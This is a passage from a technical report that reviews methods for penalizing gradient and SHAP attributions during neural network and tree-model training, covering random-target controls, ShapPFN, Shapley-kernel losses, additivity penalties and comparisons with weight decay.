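| Ordinary | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| VisFIS with random importance | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |
| VisFIS with annotated importance | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |

On the shifted test data, the annotations raised accuracy on all three datasets, while random importance scores lowered it. The gain was largest on CLEVR-XAI, whose artificial images come with exact masks, and smallest on VQA-HAT, where the annotations record which parts of a blurred image people chose to sharpen. Precise masks may explain part of this difference, but the datasets also differ in other ways. On test data without the shift, the annotations also raised accuracy, by between 1.2 and 3.0 points, and random scores again lowered it.

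The full method's accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of the attribution penalties. On shifted CLEVR-XAI data, the alignment penalty alone raised accuracy to 41.6%, and the penalty on unimportant objects alone raised it to 38.9%. Training on random subsets of the objects, which uses no annotations, reached 39.1%. General regularization can therefore produce part of the gain, but the alignment penalty raised accuracy more than the random subsets did. The versions of HINT and SCR in the same comparison reached 38.0% and 37.3%, both below the result for random subsets.

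Even a correct target may improve accuracy only if the attribution method has high fidelity, meaning that its attributions describe what the network uses. Ying and colleagues compared attributions with annotations for about four million predictions on CLEVR-XAI. When fidelity was high, the answer was much more likely to be correct if the attribution matched the annotation, but when fidelity was low, matching had almost no relationship with accuracy. This is only a correlation, but one would expect it if matching the annotation helps only when fidelity is high.

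### What a random-target control measures

A random target makes it possible to split the total gain into two parts:

gain over ordinary training = (random target − ordinary training) + (real target − random target).

The gain in accuracy has two parts. The first is the effect of adding any penalty of this form, which includes regularization and less reliance on habitual answers. The second is the effect of the information in the target attributions. For HINT on VQA-CPv2, the penalty accounts for 8.0 of the 8.1 points gained and the target information for 0.1. For VisFIS on shifted CLEVR-XAI data, the gain is 7.0 points, with −3.5 from the penalty and 10.5 from the target information. Comparing only with ordinary training would have made the annotations look about equally valuable in both experiments.

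The control should resemble the real target in everything except its content. Random pixel values differ from a human mask in smoothness and marked area, so they may also be harder for a network to match. Swapping masks between images avoids this problem, but if most objects are near the center, the swapped masks still contain useful information. Erion and colleagues' random gene graph and Talies and colleagues' corner targets served as similar controls.

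Researchers should also tune λ separately for the random-target control. A λ that works well for the correct target may be far too strong for a random one, which would make the correct target's content look more valuable than it is. If the search includes λ = 0, the random target should do at least about as well as ordinary training, and the correct target then has to outperform the best regularization that a random target can provide.

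## Whether constraining SHAP values differs from constraining gradients

Most of the experiments so far penalized gradients. A gradient measures how the output responds to tiny changes in an input, while a SHAP value compares the outputs for very different inputs. A SHAP penalty therefore takes much more computation, but it is also harder to satisfy without changing the network's predictions.

### The cost of exact SHAP values

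With d features there are 2^d subsets, and the network needs an output for each one, so the features left out of a subset must be given values. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) considers three common ways to do this: drawing values from the whole dataset, drawing them only from similar cases, or using a fixed baseline such as zeros or averages.

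The fixed baseline needs one evaluation per subset, and the other rules need many. Lin and colleagues computed exact SHAP values for wines with 11 features, which gives 2,048 subsets. With 250 draws per subset, explaining one wine took about half a million evaluations of the network. Penalizing exact SHAP values during training would require repeating these evaluations for every example in every pass through the data and backpropagating through all of them. An image cut into 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ subsets, so training has to use an approximation or a special architecture.

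### How far SHAP values can move without the predictions

A SHAP value is an average of differences between pairs of outputs, v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S). If training changes none of these outputs by more than ε, no SHAP value can change by more than 2ε. Lin and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for several attribution methods. Gradients have no such limit, because even a tiny change in the output can change the slope at a given point by any amount.

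If a penalty lowers a shortcut's SHAP value from 0.5 to 0, the network's output must have changed by at least 0.25 for some input. That input must be realistic under the rule that draws only from similar cases, but under the other two rules it may combine feature values that never occur together, such as a child's height and an adult's weight.

Lin and colleagues showed the difference with two simple models of four features, one with weights 5, 0, 3 and 1 and the other with weights 0, 5, 3 and 1. The first two features were always equal, so the models made the same predictions on all realistic inputs. Their SHAP values were nearly identical when missing values were filled in from similar cases, but could differ a lot under the other rules. A penalty that uses a baseline or the whole dataset can therefore move attribution between overlapping features while the predictions stay the same. This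 happened to the attribution of sex in the census experiment.

Drawing from similar cases prevents this, but it also gives credit to a feature with a weight of zero if that feature helps predict one that the model uses. A penalty on the attribution to sex would then also discourage the network from using features that help predict sex, such as marital status, and would probably lower accuracy more.

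SHAP values can also hide a feature's influence when its effects cancel out. Suppose a model outputs 10 when it is given neither of two features, 8 with only the first, 12 with only the second and 14 with both. The first feature lowers the output by 2 on its own and raises it by 2 when the second is present, so its SHAP value is zero. If the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value can be zero for every input only if the model ignores that feature, but a penalty is computed only on the training examples.

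### Sampling subsets with the Shapley kernel

Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP values are also the solution to a regression problem. Each feature gets one number, and the numbers must add up to the difference between the full output and the output with no features. Among all such numbers, the SHAP values best predict the outputs for the other subsets, if the squared error for a subset of size |s| out of F features has the weight

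w(s) = (F − 1) / [ C(F, |s|) × |s| × (F − |s|) ],

where C(F, |s|) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, a subset of size one has a weight of 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25, and so does a subset of size three. A subset of size two has a weight of 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125. The preference for very small and very large subsets grows with the number of features. With ten features, a subset of size one counts 70 times as much as a subset of size five.

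This form suits training because each step can use a few random subsets instead of all of them. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, used it for ShapPFN, a transformer that they trained on 256,000 artificial datasets. Given a new table with some labeled rows, it predicts the labels of the others without further training. For each row it outputs a base value and one contribution φⱼ per feature, and the prediction is their sum. The added loss is

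penalty = average over sampled subsets s of w(s) × [ base + Σⱼ∈ₛ φⱼ − f(xₛ) ]²,

where f(xₛ) is the network's average output when random rows supply the missing features. Four subsets and four random rows were enough. Doubling either number hardly changed the results.

This loss makes the contributions agree with the network's SHAP values, rather than with a chosen pattern, so that a user gets an explanation along with each prediction. It also restricts the network, because it can reach zero only if the network has no interactions between features. In the two-feature example from the start of the report, the SHAP values were 6 and 4 and the base was 10. Adding each value to the base predicts outputs of 16 and 14 for the features alone, but the actual outputs were 14 and 12. These errors come from the interaction between the features, and no other contributions with the same total would fit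 better. A large penalty weight therefore pushes the network towards having no interactions.

Sena and Azevedo tested four penalty weights while tuning the model. Cosine similarity measures how closely the built-in contributions match separately computed SHAP values, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Penalty weight | ROC-AUC | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.829 | 0.979 |
| 2 | 0.826 | 0.977 |
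| 10 | 0.798 | 0.979 |
| 50 | 0.777 | 0.890 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered performance by 0.031 without improving the explanations, possibly because the network lost useful interactions. At a weight of 50, the explanations got worse too. A network without interactions is easy to explain, so the worse explanations suggest that training itself was failing.

At the chosen weight, the penalty did not measurably reduce predictive performance. Over 45 datasets, ShapPFN had an average ROC-AUC of 0.848, the same as an ordinary network with the same core design and training data. It did better on 22 datasets, worse on 21 and equally well on two. ShapPFN's architecture trained without the penalty scored 0.837. The changed output layers therefore lowered performance slightly, and the penalty made up for it.

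The loss comes from ViaSHAP, the network described in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*. ViaSHAP's built-in values are not always accurate. On the Bank32nh dataset, their cosine similarity to reference values was 0.78 and their rank correlation was 0.43. Without the final step that turns scores into probabilities, these rose to 0.95 and 0.65. A penalty on such built-in values could therefore suppress the wrong features.

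### Shapley estimation in image networks

*Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization* (Fan, Yang and Ma, 2025) applies the same idea to images. The network gives each of 196 patches a score for every class and adds up the scores to classify the image. A second pass uses only a random subset of the patches, drawn according to the Shapley kernel. The added loss is the squared difference between the total score in this pass and the sum of the scores those patches received in the full image. Each training step needs only the extra pass and ordinary backpropagation.

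On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 76.8% for ViT-B and from 75.3% to 76.3% for ResNet-50. Fan and colleagues conclude that the Shapley task improves classification, but they compare their networks with the pretrained networks they started from, which didn't get the additional training. Their ResNet-50 also uses a finer grid of internal features and needs about 60% more computation. B-cosification, a competing method without a Shapley loss, reached 76.5% with a ResNet-50. The results are therefore good evidence that the added loss does little harm to accuracy, but only weak evidence that it helps.

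They also tested a network that matches photographs with captions. On two standard datasets, the share of searches whose top result was correct rose or fell by at most 0.4 percentage points.

### Networks built from SHAP values

*Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) avoids sampling by building the SHAP calculation into the network's architecture. The networks consist of small modules that each take only two to four features. The exact SHAP values of a module with two features can be computed from just four outputs. A shallow network adds up many such modules, and its SHAP values are exact because they are the sums of the modules' SHAP values. A deep network feeds the values from one layer into the next, which lets it combine more features, but its explanations are only approximate SHAP values.

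The deep version took about four times as much computation as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. It reached 82.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.0% for a similar ordinary network, but that baseline is low, since Erion and colleagues' ordinary network reached 93% on the same dataset. The deep version was also slightly better on two simpler image sets, and about one point worse on a breast cancer dataset, at 95.9%.

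Because the attributions are part of the network, Wang and colleagues could penalize them directly. They tried an L1 penalty, which favors sparse attributions, and a penalty on the largest attribution, which spreads importance over more features. These are among the few direct tests of a penalty on the pattern of SHAP values in a neural network. The table shows averages over 50 runs.

| Dataset and penalty | Sparsity of the SHAP values | Accuracy |
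|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, none | 0.209 | 96.0% |
| Breast cancer, L1 | 0.841 | 96.0% |
| Breast cancer, largest attribution | 0.429 | 95.7% |
| Yeast proteins, none | 0.003 | 58.7% |
| Yeast proteins, L1 | 0.004 | 59.2% |
| Yeast proteins, largest attribution | 0.003 | 59.2% |

On the breast cancer data, the L1 penalty quadrupled sparsity without lowering accuracy. This fits the earlier argument about overlapping features, because several of the 30 tumor measurements describe the size of the same cells. Accuracy was also unchanged on the yeast data, but the penalty hardly changed sparsity there, so this result provides little evidence about how sparser explanations affect accuracy.

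Part of the sparsity may come from shrinking all the attributions, since that also lowers an L1 penalty. Wang and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the attributions by their mean to measure how unevenly importance was spread. For the L1 penalty on the breast cancer data, this ratio was undefined, presumably because every attribution was zero in some cases.

### SHAP-guided regularization of decision trees

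Saadallah penalized SHAP values in LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The loss is the task loss plus λ₁ times an entropy penalty and λ₂ times a stability penalty:

entropy penalty = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ, with pᵢⱼ = |φᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |φᵢₖ|,

stability penalty = 2 / (N(N − 1)M) × Σᵢ Σᵢ′≠ᵢ Σⱼ |φᵢⱼ − φᵢ′ⱼ|.

Here φᵢⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j for example i, N is the number of examples and M the number of features. The entropy is zero when one feature has all the attribution and largest when all features have equal shares. It is 0.90 for attributions of 6, 3, 1 and 0, and 1.39 for four equal attributions. Like the Gini coefficient, it doesn't change when all the attributions shrink by the same factor.

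Saadallah describes the stability penalty as a way to give similar examples similar explanations, but the formula compares all pairs of examples, however different they are. If the penalty reached zero, every example would have the same attributions. Since a prediction is the sum of its SHAP values and a constant, every example would then get the same prediction. Strengthening the penalty must therefore eventually reduce accuracy to that of a constant prediction.

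The tests covered ten datasets with 442 to 20,640 examples each. Five involved predicting a number, such as house prices or the strength of concrete, and five involved choosing a class, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous. The table shows averages.

| Measure | Plain LightGBM | SHAP-guided LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error (lower is better) | 11.78 | 11.45 |
| R² | 0.83 | 0.83 |
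| Entropy, numerical tasks (lower is better) | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Stability, numerical tasks (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| ROC-AUC, classification | 0.959 | 0.964 |
| Entropy, classification (lower is better) | 1.83 | 1.65 |
| Stability, classification (higher is better) | 0.865 | 0.860 |

The explanations became somewhat sparser, but stability fell slightly despite the penalty on instability. The improvement in squared error is hard to interpret because it averages errors in different units, so the dataset with the largest numbers dominates. R², which has no units, didn't change. ROC-AUC rose by half a percentage point, but this result has no error bars.

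Saadallah describes choosing λ₁ and λ₂ by searching for the values that minimize the combined loss. Both penalties are positive, so the combined loss is lowest when λ₁ and λ₂ are zero. A search that followed this rule exactly would therefore remove both penalties.

It is also unclear how the penalties affect the trees. LightGBM chooses where to split the data using the derivative of the loss with respect to each prediction. A SHAP penalty has no such derivative, because it depends on how the trees arrive at a prediction, and SHAP values jump whenever a split changes. Saadallah computes the total loss after each new tree and then updates the model to reduce it, but doesn't give the update rule. The penalty may only help to choose between models that LightGBM has built in the usual way, for example by deciding how many trees to keep. A large drop in accuracy would then be unlikely, even if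 sparse explanations do require a less accurate model.

In a neural network, a differentiable SHAP penalty changes all the weights at every step and can lead to a function that ordinary training would not produce. The results for trees therefore don't show whether the same penalties would raise or lower a neural network's accuracy.

### Learning SHAP values from tree models

Tree models can also supply targets for a neural network. Cheng, Qu and Lee (2023) observed in *SHAPNN* that adding columns of random numbers to a small flower dataset misled a neural network but barely affected LightGBM. In response, they trained part of a network to estimate the SHAP values of boosted tree models, then passed these estimates to the layer that makes the prediction. The table shows the ROC-AUC for a plain network and for FT-Transformer, a stronger design for tabular data.

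| Dataset | Plain network | With SHAPNN | FT-Transformer | With SHAPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.849 | 0.857 |
| Electricity | 0.790 | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| Iris flowers | 0.946 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Epsilon | 0.883 | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.894 |
| Forest cover | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Performance rose in all ten comparisons, by an average of 0.012 for the plain network and 0.007 for the transformer. But the tree models' SHAP values add up to their predictions, apart from a constant, so the network also learned what a strong competing model would predict, which may explain the gains. The gain on the electricity data was larger when several tree models supplied the targets, which fits this explanation. Cheng and colleagues don't report a network that learned from the trees' predictions alone. Their loss also doesn't constrain the finished network's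 own SHAP values, because the last layer can use the estimates in any way.

### Moving a network towards additivity

An additive model adds up a separate function of each feature, and its SHAP values describe it completely. Each feature's SHAP value is its function's value minus that function's average. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) uses this connection to train additive models that output their SHAP values directly, and proves that SHAP explanations share additive models' limited ability to represent complex functions. In other models, a feature's SHAP value also includes a share of its interactions with other features.

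Di Cecco's penalty makes a network more additive instead of pushing its SHAP values towards a target. It takes two examples, x and x̃, and swaps feature i between them:

Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x with x̃ᵢ) − f(x̃ with xᵢ) + f(x̃).

The penalty is the average of Qᵢ² over pairs of examples and a random selection of features. If the four outputs are 20, 12, 14 and 10, as in the first SHAP example, then Q is 20 − 12 − 14 + 10 = 4, which is the part that the two features produce only together. In an additive model the four outputs cancel, so Q is always zero. A penalty on second derivatives would not work for ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Di Cecco's penalty needs no derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, but it roughly triples the computation needed for training.

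On the Californian housing data, the error rose steadily with λ.

| λ | Mean squared error | Interactions removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.378 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.399 | 98.6% |
| 10 | 0.423 | 99.9% |
| 300 | 0.470 | 99.99% |

Additivity explains only part of the increase in error at λ = 300. A network of the same width that was additive by construction had an error of about 0.44, so the remaining 0.03 probably comes from the difficulty of training with such a strong penalty.

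Di Cecco also used λ = 1 on six datasets, with a larger network and three runs each.

| Dataset | Examples | Error at λ = 0 | Error at λ = 1 | Change | Interactions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian housing | 20,433 | 0.282 | 0.328 | +16% | 98% |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 4.74 | 4.40 | −7% | 97% |
| Red wine | 1,599 | 0.534 | 0.448 | −16% | 74% |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 64.2 | 70.4 | +10% | 79% |
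| Bike rentals | 728 | 0.373 | 0.377 | +1% | 83% |
| Boston housing | 506 | 9.90 | 10.65 | +8% | 78% |

He concludes that additivity reduces accuracy mainly on large datasets. The table only partly supports this, because the error also rose on the three smallest datasets. However, the changes for abalone and Boston housing are smaller than the variation between runs. The improvement on wine is the most reliable. In a separate test, every value of λ between 0.3 and 3 lowered the error in all ten runs.

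Three medical datasets with 303 to 768 patients support his conclusion better. At λ = 1, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.895 to 0.924 for heart disease and from 0.812 to 0.838 for diabetes, while the penalty removed 99.7% of the interactions. Predictions of how diabetes progresses, the third task, also improved. But the unpenalized networks were clearly overfitting, and the results for heart disease varied widely between runs. Di Cecco doesn't report results for the same networks with a standard regularizer.

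### Weight decay as a comparison

The most obvious standard regularizer is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. It also makes SHAP values more stable. Lin and colleagues prove that, with a fixed baseline or values from the whole dataset,

change in the SHAP values ≤ 2√d × L × change in the input,

where L is the steepest slope of the network's output anywhere, and both changes are ordinary straight-line distances. Smaller weights give a lower limit on L, so weight decay should make the attributions less sensitive to small changes in the input.

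Lin and colleagues confirmed this on the wine data and three image datasets by adding random noise to the inputs and measuring how much the SHAP values changed. More weight decay meant smaller changes. The correlation between the attributions before and after the noise also increased, so the effect was not just a result of smaller attributions. Test accuracy hardly differed between the levels of weight decay on wine, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but fell at high levels on Imagenette.

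To be worth using, a penalty that stabilizes SHAP values therefore has to make them more stable than weight decay does at the same accuracy, or reach the same stability with less computation. Neither Saadallah's comparison nor a comparison with an unregularized neural network tests this. For sparse attributions, the closest test is the mortality experiment by Erion and colleagues, where an attribution penalty outperformed a tuned penalty on squared weights, but that experiment used expected gradients rather than SHAP values based on feature subsets.

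### Where direct evidence is thin

Only Wang and colleagues' small experiments and the census study directly penalized SHAP values, or a close equivalent, to give a neural network a chosen explanation. ShapPFN and the image networks of Fan and colleagues are trained to produce accurate SHAP values, whatever those values are. Their results show that a network can do this with little loss of predictive accuracy, but not how much accuracy it would lose if the values also had to be sparse or stay at zero for a shortcut feature.

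None of these experiments compares a gradient constraint with a SHAP constraint on the same network and target. The bound on SHAP values gives a reason to expect different results, especially when the network relies heavily on a shortcut that has a small gradient at the training examples. A fair test would match the two networks by how many predictions change when the shortcut changes, because each penalty has an advantage on measures based on the attribution it constrains.
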